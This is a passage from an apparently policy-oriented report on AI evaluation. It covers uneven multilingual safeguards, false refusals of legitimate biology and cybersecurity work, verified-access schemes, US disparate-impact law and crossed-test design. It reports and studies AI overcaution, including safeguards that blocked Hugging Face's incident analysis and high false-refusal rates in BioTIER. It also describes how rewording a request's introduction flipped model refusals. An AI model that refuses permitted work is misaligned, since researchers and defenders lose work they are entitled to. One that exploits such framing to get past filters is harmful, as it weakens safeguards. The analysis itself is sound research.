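Yoon and colleagues found that, in most cases, speakers of other languages got less protection than English speakers and also lost more helpfulness, although weaker safeguards might be expected to interfere less. Even in Chinese, where protection was nearly equal to English, most of the models lost more helpfulness than they did in English.

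Refusals explained only part of the loss in helpfulness. On two of the three sets of harmless requests, the original and altered models refused at similar rates, but the original models' answers were often less complete or practical. A developer could therefore eliminate false refusals in every language and still give some users worse answers.

Unlike the other three models, Qwen3 had safeguards that interfered less with harmless requests in other languages than in English, apparently because they often failed to activate outside English. A fairness tester who looked only at harmless requests would see a benefit to speakers of those languages and miss that the model was also protecting them less.

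Altering a model to stop it refusing might damage it in other ways, so Yoon and colleagues also trained two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model from the same starting point, one on 20,000 English safety examples and the other on 20,000 ordinary instructions. The judge preferred the version without safety examples in 57.9% of English comparisons and in an average of 41.6% of comparisons in other languages.

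This confirms that safety training can affect languages differently. But English speakers lost the most here, as they did with the larger Qwen3. It therefore does not confirm the double disadvantage for other languages that appeared in most of the main results, and that finding still depends on the altered models. To check it, researchers would need to repeat the training experiment with a model from another family, such as Gemma, and with safety examples in several languages.

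### Did separate agencies cause these failures?

The experiments show that crossed failures exist, but they don't show that separate agencies cause them. Developers train models to refuse, and larger developers such as Anthropic often test for both fairness and catastrophic risk themselves.

Training data is a simpler explanation for the differences between languages. Zhang and colleagues note that Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, is about 42.6% English and 0.01% Swahili. Developers also do most of their safety training and testing in English. A model built this way would probably have uneven safeguards no matter which agencies examined it.

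An agency with a narrow remit can still take part in tests that combine security and fairness. Britain's AISI joined the ten-language project, although the government has told it not to focus on bias. A safeguard that fails in Swahili is a security weakness, so a security institute has reason to look for such failures. It has less reason to look for harmless questions that a model refuses in English and answers in Swahili, or for answers that are less useful in Arabic.

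Separate evaluators could still make such failures last longer if each rewards developers for improving only the average it checks. To find out, researchers could run the same crossed test on successive models from several developers, before and after an evaluator narrows what it tests. If narrowing has this effect, refusals should become more reliable on the requests the evaluator still tests, while the gaps between groups stay the same or grow. Developers the evaluator does not examine would serve as a comparison.

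## Who is wrongly refused when safeguards against misuse are tuned alone?

Much legitimate work in biology and cybersecurity looks dangerous. When a misuse evaluator counts only refusals of harmful requests, overcautious safeguards therefore often block researchers and defenders, especially if the developer can't check who they are.

### What a filter can and cannot see

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that it wanted to use AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. It first tried commercial frontier models, but the analysis required sending them large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download,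 on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

A log full of attack commands looks much the same whether the sender is investigating a break-in or planning one. The attacker, meanwhile, was not bound by any provider's rules. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face's switch to a Chinese model drew even more attention than the attack.

This account comes only from Hugging Face, which did not name the models or the providers, so outsiders cannot repeat the requests. Hugging Face also hosts open models, so it benefits from a story in which an open model succeeds where closed models failed. But it wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

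Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) give a more controlled example in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. They wrote two requests that differed only in their introductions. Both asked the model to search a company's cloud storage for files that might contain passwords, download them and delete the activity logs. Three frontier models refused one request and complied with the other.

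Attackers can lie about their purpose, so a filter that relies on stated purposes will stop only the careless ones. If the filter ignores stated purposes, an honest investigator who sends the same request as an attacker will be treated the same way.

### Five thousand false refusals to stop ten attackers

False refusals can greatly outnumber stopped attacks even when a filter is accurate, because attackers are rare. Suppose that a model receives one million biology requests, of which ten are malicious. These figures are invented. The filter catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest:

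- malicious requests blocked: 10 × 99% = 9.9
- legitimate requests blocked: 999,990 × 0.5% ≈ 5,000

Only about one blocked request in 500 is malicious.

Suppose a misuse evaluator scores the filter only on the first figure. The developer makes the filter stricter, so that it catches 99.9% of malicious requests but wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate ones. Per million requests, it now stops 0.09 more malicious ones and wrongly refuses about 15,000 more legitimate ones. That is roughly 167,000 more false refusals for each additional malicious request stopped.

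False refusals could still be worthwhile if the same safeguard stopped a request that would otherwise have led to a pandemic. They would be much harder to justify if the attacker could get the same answer from another model. But an evaluator that never counts false refusals cannot weigh them against the harm prevented.

### What should a model refuse in biology?

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, tried to draw the line for biology. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote 542 prompts in three sets:

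- 249 prompts about catastrophic risks, such as how to obtain live dangerous pathogens. Models should refuse these for almost everyone.
- 149 prompts about dual-use research, such as general methods of engineering viruses. Models should refuse these for the public but answer verified researchers.
- 144 prompts about related biology, including harmless questions on risky subjects. Models should answer these for everyone.

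The researchers ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models. On the first two sets combined, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered over 98% of the third set, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 78.7%. Models that refused more of the dangerous requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones.

These two models' false refusals were concentrated among the harmless questions on risky subjects, which the experts had included to test the boundary. A student asking ordinary biology questions would probably be wrongly refused far less often.

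Greater caution does not always cause this many wrongful refusals. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the first two sets rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the share of harmless prompts it answered changed by at most about 2 percentage points. Even the four strictest models answered most of the prompts on one catastrophic subject, which Marshall and colleagues do not name for safety reasons.

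The scoring of the second set matters most for working scientists. BioTIER sends every prompt as an ordinary user, so a model gets credit for refusing all 149 dual-use prompts, even though Marshall and colleagues think verified researchers should get answers. These prompts make up 37% of the refusal score. A developer that tuned a model to this score without offering verification would get a higher score by blocking vaccine researchers.

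The benefit of a strict model also depends on what other models will answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 prompts in the first two sets at least 40% of the time. An attacker can easily switch to it, while a scientist whose employer has approved only one AI product may not be able to. However, BioTIER records whether a model gave the requested content, not whether that content was correct, so an attacker who switches to a weaker model might get worse help.

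### Judging a cyber request by its content

Linder and colleagues propose that developers of cybersecurity safeguards give little weight to stated intent and ask five questions about the content of a request:

1. How much of an attack would the answer carry out?
2. How much harm could that attack do?
3. How much technical expertise would the answer provide?
4. How much would it help someone defend a system?
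5. How often do legitimate users ask for this?

Checking a private program for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack. Looking for common security flaws contributes a little, and writing code to exploit them contributes a lot. If the model also finds vulnerable targets on the internet and runs the code against them, it has carried out most of the attack.

This would let a developer allow requests to search for flaws but refuse requests to attack strangers' computers, instead of banning the whole subject. It also makes the value to defenders an explicit part of the decision. But the ratings depend on expert judgement, and each developer must still decide how much risk to accept. Attackers can also split an attack into small requests that each look harmless, so Linder and colleagues say developers need other controls that track requests over time.

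The fifth question could create a fairness problem. Linder and colleagues treat a rarely seen request as a possible sign of malice, much as drug wholesalers treated unusual buprenorphine orders as suspicious. But a defender who maintains old or uncommon equipment may need unusual help. If the experts who judge what is normal come mainly from large Western companies, they may underestimate how often defenders elsewhere make such requests.

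### How verification shifts the burden

A developer that cannot judge a user's intent from a request can check who the user is instead. Under verified access, the developer loosens safeguards for people or institutions that prove who they are and what they do. This should reduce false refusals without helping most attackers, but people who cannot get verified still face the public safeguards.

Suppose legitimate users in each of two countries send 100,000 requests, with every user sending the same number. In Country A, 80% of users are verified, compared with 20% in Country B. The public filter never blocks verified users, but it wrongly refuses 0.5% of legitimate requests from everyone else.

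| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Requests from unverified users | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| False refusals without verification | 500 | 500 |
| False refusals with verification | 100 | 400 |
| False refusals with verification and a stricter public filter (2%) | 400 | 1,600 |

Adding verification while keeping the same filter reduces false refusals in both countries, but Country B now has four times as many as Country A. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the total or the gap matters more. A fairness tester who sent identical requests from unverified accounts in both countries would find no difference, because the filter treats those accounts the same way.

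The last row is more worrying. Verification removes half of the legitimate requests from the public pool, so if attackers rarely get verified, their share of the remaining requests roughly doubles. The developer then has a reason to make the public filter stricter, and fewer influential customers will complain. If it does, Country A would still be better off than before verification, but Country B would have more than three times as many false refusals. The example leaves out the differences between dialects and languages described in the previous section, which could widen the gap.

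Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that its public models have safeguards that "block most cyber work", while verified security teams can apply for fewer blocks. But the company has loosened some public safeguards. *Made with Fable 5.1* says Anthropic expects users of its coding tool to see about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session than with the previous safeguards on Fable 5, partly because it decided to let the public model search for software flaws.

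Anthropic's newest filters flag harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology 85% less often than the original Fable 5 filters did. Professional research questions in biology still go to the company's Opus models instead of Fable, its strongest model, unless the researcher has been verified. The improvement has therefore mainly helped people with basic questions.

### Who can qualify?

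Anthropic's cyber programme has had three levels of access since October 2026, which Blanco (2026) lists in *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* as Defense, Red Team and Specialized. According to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), specialists accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters.

Access has also depended on location. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, only certain US organisations could use it. The company said it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible, but its announcement gave no criteria for choosing them. It also developed its access programme for life scientists with the US government. Since the October expansion, all three levels of the cyber programme have included Mythos 5.1.

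There is a security argument for limiting access by country. Anthropic already blocks access to Claude from some parts of the world, and TechSpot's *Anthropic says it blocked state-sponsored attempts to use Claude for bioweapons research* (2026) reports at least five cases in which suspected rogue actors got around those controls. The cases suggest that the threat is real, but also that determined users can evade a geographical block, which still keeps out honest scientists who follow the rules.

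Professional credentials do not rule out misuse either. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support weapons development. A verification scheme must therefore keep monitoring people after admitting them, which makes it more expensive to run.

OpenAI's rules for biology depend more on the institution. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity, a verifiable link to an organisation and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. The terms list no permitted or excluded countries. They do ask applicants to declare whether they have:

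- policies and reporting channels for misconduct;
- controls against misuse by their own staff;
- a named person who monitors insider threats and oversees use of the programme.

A pharmaceutical company probably has all three already. A small university laboratory may have to create them, and its country may have few institutions that can help. Customers, except certain government bodies, must also cover OpenAI's costs if someone uses their access in breach of the terms and a third party makes a claim.

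OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers less restricted services to "select institutions" that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledges there that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. Restricting access this way may be a sensible way to manage risk, but it favors institutions with lawyers and security staff.

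### Getting an award is not the same as using it

Discounts and free accounts do not necessarily solve this problem. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced 10,000 free or discounted places in August 2026. A principal investigator at an academic or nonprofit research institution must apply before the rest of the laboratory can join. Researchers who get a place still face Fable's blocks on professional biology.

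In *After the Award* (2026), Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University in New York, studied what happens between being granted access to advanced AI or computing power and using it. Lavinda collected 15 routes by which academics and nonprofits can get this access. Ten met the study's criteria, such as having public terms and accepting applications. AI models then coded each programme's documents in two separate passes.

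Nine of the ten programmes stated who was eligible, and five accepted only certain types of institution. Lavinda had expected many hidden requirements but found only three across all ten. The documents were less clear about what happened after an award. Six programmes did not specify how long access lasted, and seven reported no measure of whether recipients used it or what they achieved. In eight or nine programmes, depending on the coding pass, the terms did not clearly show that a researcher could start the intended work without further action by their institution.

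The figure of eight or nine includes doubtful cases, and the two passes gave the same classification for only five of the ten programmes on this problem. The sample is also small and mostly American.

Lavinda then followed one award at an American university. The provider had granted a research team 25 places, but university policy required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. The request generated an automatic ticket but no substantive reply within 18 days. Lavinda ran the project, so was not a neutral observer, and one case cannot show how common such delays are.

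The study suggests that verification by a developer may be only the first obstacle. A university with an established approval process can start research soon after it is awarded a place, while one without has to create a process first. If developers report only how many places they have awarded, their reports won't show this difference.

### The case for favouring defenders

Differential access, which gives defenders better access than other users, is unequal by design. Supporters argue that attackers can use stolen or openly available models regardless of the rules, so organisations become easier to attack if developers withhold their best tools from defenders. Access should be wide for low-risk abilities, controlled for those in between, and narrow for the most dangerous ones. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) also proposes tiers for biology.

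Choosing which defenders get access to a powerful model is the hard part. A large software supplier can use the model safely, and each flaw it fixes protects many customers. A rural hospital may need help more urgently but have no one who can operate the model or keep it secure. If a developer favours those most able to use the model, each user it admits may improve security more, while organisations that are already vulnerable fall further behind.

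Developers can reduce this conflict by providing a service instead of the model. Anthropic (2026) announced free security scans for open-source software projects in October, along with a programme that sends engineers and threat research to defenders of power grids, water systems and transport. A water company could benefit without qualifying as an expert user, although someone still has to choose which water companies get the engineers.

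Defenders also have to be verified before an attack. Hugging Face's attackers moved through its systems over a weekend, which leaves little time to apply. The company advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own computers before an incident. That is less practical for a clinic without suitable computers or staff than for a technology company.

### Who checks the selection?

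Developers themselves mostly decide who gets access. OpenAI's biology terms let it suspend access at its sole discretion and mention no outside appeal. Under the rules of the AI for Science programme, which gives researchers free credits, Anthropic's selection decisions are "final and binding". Anthropic judges applicants on their credentials and institutional affiliation, among other things. A capable independent scientist could therefore lose out for lacking an affiliation, without posing any greater risk.

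Developers have good reasons to keep some discretion. Publishing every test applicants must pass would help attackers pass them, and a slow appeals process could let a suspected attacker keep access in the meantime. But an outside body could review the decisions confidentially and publish totals without revealing how to cheat the tests.

Government involvement does not guarantee this check. Executive Order 14409 lets developers and the US government choose trusted partners together, without published criteria. The catastrophic risk testers in Britain and the United States could examine how well verification keeps attackers out, but fairness between applicants is outside their stated priorities. An equality regulator might be interested in the selection, but it would need access to applications and refusal records.

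Those records would be needed because the published figures do not break down false refusals by country or type of institution. BioTIER labels prompts by subject, pathogen and apparent skill, but not by the user's country or institution. Lavinda counts access programmes, not refusals. Anthropic's reductions of 60% and 85% are averages over users, and Hugging Face describes a single incident. It therefore remains conjecture that scientists in poorer countries or smaller laboratories are wrongly refused more often.

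Developers could settle much of this from their own records. They would need to count applications and approvals and measure waiting times for each country and type of institution, then have experts review a sample of blocked requests from unverified users. Data on applicants alone would leave out people who never applied because they expected to be turned down.

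## Are the two kinds of harm held to different standards of proof and openness?

A scientist wrongly blocked by a biology filter can usually appeal only to the developer, while a job applicant who suspects discrimination by a screening tool can complain to a federal agency and then sue. The table compares the usual arrangements in the United States on recourse and four other points.

| | Discrimination in hiring | Catastrophic risk |
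|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | A complaint, or a gap between groups' results | A test result that suggests a dangerous ability, or an incident |
| When testing happens | Often after employers have started using the tool | Mostly before release |
| What the public sees | Court filings and settlements | Developers' own reports; government cyber benchmarks are classified |
| What follows | Back pay, sometimes damages, and a changed practice | Stronger safeguards or a delay; fines for breaking state reporting rules |
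| Whether an affected person can complain | Yes, to an agency and then a court | People can report incidents in California, but only the attorney general can sue under its law |

Neither fairness evaluation nor catastrophic-risk evaluation is consistently more open. Federal law forbids the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) from publishing workers' complaints, and employers rarely publish how many people they select from each group. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long accounts of their misuse tests, but they choose what to include.

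Penalties aren't clearly harsher for one kind of harm either. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation of its catastrophic risk law. Under Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, a victim of intentional discrimination can get at most $300,000 in damages on top of lost pay. But a case with thousands of victims could cost an employer far more than $1 million.

Under the EU's AI Act, anyone can complain to a national authority about a high-risk system such as a hiring tool, but only companies that build on a general-purpose model have a formal right to complain about it.

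### The four-fifths guideline

In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted guidelines on how employers select staff. Under their four-fifths guideline, officials divide each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. They generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure disadvantages a group.

Suppose a screening tool passes 60% of men and 42% of women:

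42% / 60% = 0.70

The ratio is below 0.80, so the tool fails, but that does not make it illegal. At trial, the applicants must first show that a particular practice caused the gap. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with less effect on the group.

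The ratio also doesn't account for how many people applied. If 50 men and 50 women applied and the tool passed 30 men and 21 women, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. With 500 of each and the same pass rates, it would almost never occur by chance. A tool can also meet the ratio standard while affecting many people. If 5,000 men and 5,000 women apply and the pass rates are 60% and 50%, the ratio is 0.83, but the tool passes 500 fewer women than men. The guidelines therefore let officials consider statistical significance too.

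The guideline would be a poor test of false refusals. If a model wrongly refuses 1% of one group's harmless requests and 4% of another's, it answers 99% and 96%. The ratio of those two rates is 0.97, so the model passes easily even though it wrongly refuses the second group four times as often.

### How much of the guideline is left?

The federal retreat from disparate impact began with President Trump's order of April 2025. It went further on 9 June 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, declared the guidelines unconstitutional. Its *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that the guidelines push employers to make decisions by race to avoid being sued. It cites the case of New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates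 had done better. The Supreme Court later ruled that this violated Title VII.

The opinion would make each step of a case harder for applicants. They would have to show from the start that the practice itself caused the gap. The employer would need only a rational business purpose, and the opinion presumes that tests and background checks are job-related. If the cost or effectiveness of an alternative were reasonably debatable, the employer would win.

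The opinion acknowledges that the guidelines were still in effect. Christopher Patrick, an employment lawyer, told SHRM, a human resources association, that the opinion marks a significant shift in the federal position but does not change the statute.

The EEOC plans to rescind its own interpretive parts of the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Other agencies could keep their own interpretations, the publication adds. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Private parties could still sue, and courts could still consider the ratio as evidence.

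The EEOC may also lose much of its data. In July 2026 it voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers give the race and sex of their staff (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate. The reports don't cover rejected applicants, so they never provided the figures for a four-fifths test, but they helped the commission decide where to investigate. Without them it would depend more on the 88,000 or so complaints it gets each year, and applicants often don't know that software rejected them.

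The National Women's Law Center (2026) defends disparate-impact liability, arguing that it made employers examine their selection criteria more rigorously. If that is right, part of the loss will be tests that employers no longer run, which would be hard for outsiders to see.

### Testing by lawsuit

*Mobley v. Workday* is a lawsuit over a hiring tool that nobody had to test publicly before employers used it. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. He sued the company in 2023, and others later joined him. The claims include discrimination by race, age and disability, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*.

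The EEOC supported Mobley early in the case and cited its guidance on hiring software, which it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley invite other applicants to join the age claim. Workday had asked for a stricter standard of evidence at that stage, but Lin required only substantial allegations that the applicants were in a similar position, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. Courts can therefore act on fairly weak evidence in discrimination cases too, at least when deciding whether to let a case continue.

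Workday then argued that federal age law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The June opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel does not directly affect the age claim, because it does not cover age discrimination. The four-fifths guideline does not formally cover age either.

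After more than three years, these rulings have settled who may sue and over what, but not whether the software discriminates. To find out, the applicants need to know how many people over and under 40 the software screened, and how many in each group it recommended. If a higher court accepts Workday's argument, the age claim could end before anyone has made that comparison in public.

### When is a model too dangerous to release without safeguards?

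The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A model crosses it if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it releases such a model.

The definition contains no number, so OpenAI has to judge the evidence. It starts with automated tests, such as the 60 questions on practical know-how described earlier, and can follow them with tests by experts. An internal group reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, who decide.

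GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 83.8%, above the 80% expert baseline, only because OpenAI counted its refusals as correct. The test had 60 questions, so the margin of error could be as much as 9 points either way, and the model's true ability might still be below the baseline. A high score also does not show that a beginner could make a weapon with the model's help.

A controlled trial would be stronger evidence. Suppose 100 beginners attempt a harmless laboratory task that needs the same skills, 50 with the model and 50 without it. If 15 succeed with the model and 5 succeed without it, the model has probably helped. OpenAI would still have to decide whether the task was close enough to making a weapon and whether the help was "meaningful".

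OpenAI has sometimes acted without such proof. In July 2025 it applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the product met the definition.

The two regimes therefore treat doubt differently. When OpenAI does not know whether a model could have answered a question, it assumes the model could. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading of Title VII, doubt about whether a fairer alternative would work counts against the applicant. But OpenAI wrote its own rule and can revise it, whereas employers can be held to Title VII in court.

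### A score of 95% can mean almost anything

Different standards of proof would be easier to justify if testers measured how serious each harm is, but they seldom do. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, January 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, including tests for bias and for harmful answers. It found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail results. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those base the levels on something like earlier research or an industry standard.

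Suppose two models each fail 5 of 100 prompts, so both score 95%. The first writes five insulting stereotypes. The second writes four, and also gives a usable step towards growing a pathogen. A fairness score of 95% and a misuse score of 95% are just as hard to compare, because neither measures how much harm the failures would do.

Pass rates also leave out how often people make the requests. Yu and colleagues calculate that models with similar scores can differ about tenfold in risk once frequency is included. They recommend multiplying severity by likelihood, as safety engineers do. That would work better for insults or fraud than for a pandemic, because nobody has good data on how often someone would use a model to start one. It would also require a common scale for harms as different as a lost job and a death, and setting that scale is partly a moral choice.

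The review covers published benchmarks, many of them academic, and counts each one equally. It does not show whether government testers, whose work is partly secret, grade severity any better.

### Does irreversible harm justify acting on weaker evidence?

The main argument for a lower standard of proof for catastrophic risk is that nobody can undo a catastrophe. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* that has probability *p*. A regulator that compares expected costs should act when

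*p* > *C/L*

A regulator that acts whenever the expected harm exceeds the cost of acting can end up with two very different standards of proof. If a month's delay costs $5 million and the catastrophe would cost $1 billion, the regulator should act when the probability of catastrophe is above 0.5%. If withdrawing a hiring tool also costs $5 million, but the tool's discrimination would cost applicants $10 million, the probability of discrimination has to be above 50%, which is about the standard civil courts use.

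The same calculation can also support earlier action on discrimination. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period at issue. Not all of those applications went through AI screening, and most would have been rejected anyway. But if a widely used tool could cost applicants $500 million, the regulator should act when the probability of that harm is 1%. Some of the harm is also irreversible, because back pay arrives years later and does not restore a career.

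Taken too far, the formula lets a regulator justify almost any precaution by imagining a large enough loss, and no test can prove that a dangerous ability is absent. Precautions also harm some people, such as the researchers and defenders whom strict filters refuse. The Office of Legal Counsel similarly argues that acting on weak statistics about discrimination can lead employers to treat other people unfairly. Weak evidence is easier to defend as grounds for a temporary measure, such as a month of extra testing, than for a fine.

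The case for secrecy also has limits. A detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help an attacker, but the share of harmful requests the model refused in each language is less revealing. Attackers could still use those figures to find the language with the weakest safeguards, so a tester might give the figures to the developer first and publish them after the developer fixes the problem.

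Individual remedies make more sense for discrimination than for a catastrophe such as a pandemic, where nobody can say in advance who would die. Discrimination usually has identifiable victims, and they know things about their own cases that an agency does not.

### Which differences are accidental?

Some differences in how the two harms are treated are defensible because they follow from the harms themselves, while others are accidents of which agency was assigned the work. The defensible differences include testing for dangerous abilities before release, keeping attack details secret, and giving people who lose a job a right to sue.

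Testing hiring tools late seems to be an accident rather than a necessity, because a developer can run invented CVs through a tool before selling it, as one British team did with language models. New York City already requires employers to publish yearly selection rates and ratios for some hiring tools, although it sets no passing score. Tests on invented CVs would miss problems that arise only with real applicants, so regulators would need later checks as well.

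The lack of a remedy for false refusals also looks accidental. A vaccine researcher blocked by a filter is as identifiable as a rejected job applicant. The researcher's harm will usually be smaller, which may justify a quick review instead of a lawsuit, but it doesn't justify having no outside review.

Federal officials deliberately retreated from disparate impact, citing constitutional reasons. A joint evaluator under the same government would probably have had to follow the same policy.

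### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, can act on harms of both kinds under one law, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Roughly, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

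The FTC has applied the law to bias before. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition, after alleging that the company's system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters and did so more often in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. In 2024 it accused IntelliVision of falsely claiming that its facial recognition software had no racial or gender bias.

The FTC's current inquiry into AI safety incidents began in summer 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It became public a day after AI companies signed the self-regulation accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies,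 according to an unnamed source in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

These powers go well beyond those of the catastrophic risk testers, who depend on developers' cooperation. The FTC can demand internal records and compare them with what a company told its customers. It has to decide only whether the company misled people or harmed them unfairly, not whether a model is too dangerous. An FTC official said that existing law was sufficient and that the agency was not asking the companies to change anything at this stage, according to a Chinese news report (杨, *美FTC被曝加大对Anthropic、OpenAI等AI巨头调查力度*). According to the same report, the inquiry extends to METR, an independent organisation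 that tests AI models. Including METR could show how much developers let outsiders see, but it could also make outside testers more cautious about what they put in writing.

The inquiry still has the usual weaknesses of acting after incidents have happened. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It normally obtains an order and can seek fines if the company violates the order. The FTC accepts reports from the public but does not resolve individual complaints. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, so the same official oversees both the government's cooperation with the companies and its investigation of them.

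None of these accounts mentions discrimination or false refusals. The FTC could ask about both under the same law, for example by requesting each company's refusal rates by language along with its incident records.

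## How could separate evaluators recover what is lost?

Two evaluators can recover part of what is lost without merging. One of them has to run a crossed test, which varies both the user and the harmfulness of the request, and someone has to be able to make the developer respond to the result. There are at least five ways to arrange this. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes the newest, in which a federal body would assign independent auditors to AI developers.

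| Arrangement | What it could recover | Main cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency with two divisions | A director who can order a crossed test and act on all of it | A reorganisation; disputes about bias may reach the security work | A minister or director starves one division |
| Two agencies with a duty to consult | Warnings about gaps before testing starts | Staff time and delay | The agency that decides ignores the advice |
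| Shared model access and results | Refusal rates by group for harmful requests | Secure systems and cleared staff | Developers withdraw voluntary access |
| One common test standard | Minimum scores on harmful and harmless requests for every developer | Agreement on a list of hazards | Averages hide gaps; governments add political targets |
| Independent clearinghouse | Auditors whom developers did not choose | Fees, accreditation and a new body | Developers stay out, or auditors split the work as agencies do now |

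Nobody has compared the five in practice, so most of these entries are inferences from other fields.

### A crossed test with 24 cells

Suppose the evaluators choose two types of request (harmless and harmful), three languages (English, Arabic and Swahili) and four ways of presenting the user:

1. no introduction;
2. an introduction that gives only the user's job;
3. the same introduction, plus membership of group X;
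4. the same introduction, plus membership of group Y.

That makes 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 combinations, or cells. The design includes a job-only introduction because Haq and Saldías found many more evasions when prompts introduced the user at all, whatever the user's race. Comparing the third presentation with the second isolates the effect of the group.

Now suppose the model refuses 5% of harmless requests when users give only their job, and the tester wants to notice if the rate for group X is 10%. A common choice is to accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and to require 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Each cell then needs about

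*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430 responses

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket is the random variation in the two refusal rates, and the denominator is the square of the difference the tester wants to find. Testing all 24 cells takes about 10,300 responses. The same number per cell would also detect a fall from 95% to 90% in refusals of harmful requests.

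The total rises once the tester corrects for multiple comparisons. Testing the other three presentations against the job-only one, in each language and for both types of request, takes 18 comparisons. Even if the model treated everyone alike, the chance of at least one false alarm would be more than half. The simplest correction divides the 5% false-alarm risk by 18, which raises the requirement to about 810 responses per cell, or 19,400 in all.

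A tester could save effort by pooling the three languages. With 430 responses per cell, each presentation would have 1,290 responses for each type of request, enough to detect a rise from 5% to about 7.7%. But pooling could hide a gap that exists only in Swahili.

The calculation also treats every response as independent. Ten replies to one prompt tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than one reply to each of ten prompts. Finding 430 different harmful prompts may be hard, since even BioTIER has only 249 about catastrophic biological risks. Using the same prompts in every cell helps, because a prompt that is unusually easy to refuse then affects all the cells similarly.

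Running the model 10,300 times takes little work compared with checking the replies. At two minutes per reply, checking them all would take one person about 340 hours, or ten working weeks. The tester could use an AI judge for most replies and have native speakers check a sample in each language. Translators and biologists would cost extra, but an agency the size of Britain's AISI could afford the whole test without a reorganisation.

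### What could testers share if the harmful prompts are secret?

A fairness evaluator does not need to see classified prompts to learn whether a model refuses them evenly. The two agencies could divide the work like this:

1. The fairness evaluator writes the four presentations and has native speakers check them.
2. The misuse tester adds them to its secret prompts, which cleared translators have put into the three languages, and runs the harmful half of the test.
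3. The misuse tester returns the number of refusals in each of the 12 harmful cells.
4. The fairness evaluator runs the harmless half and puts the two together.

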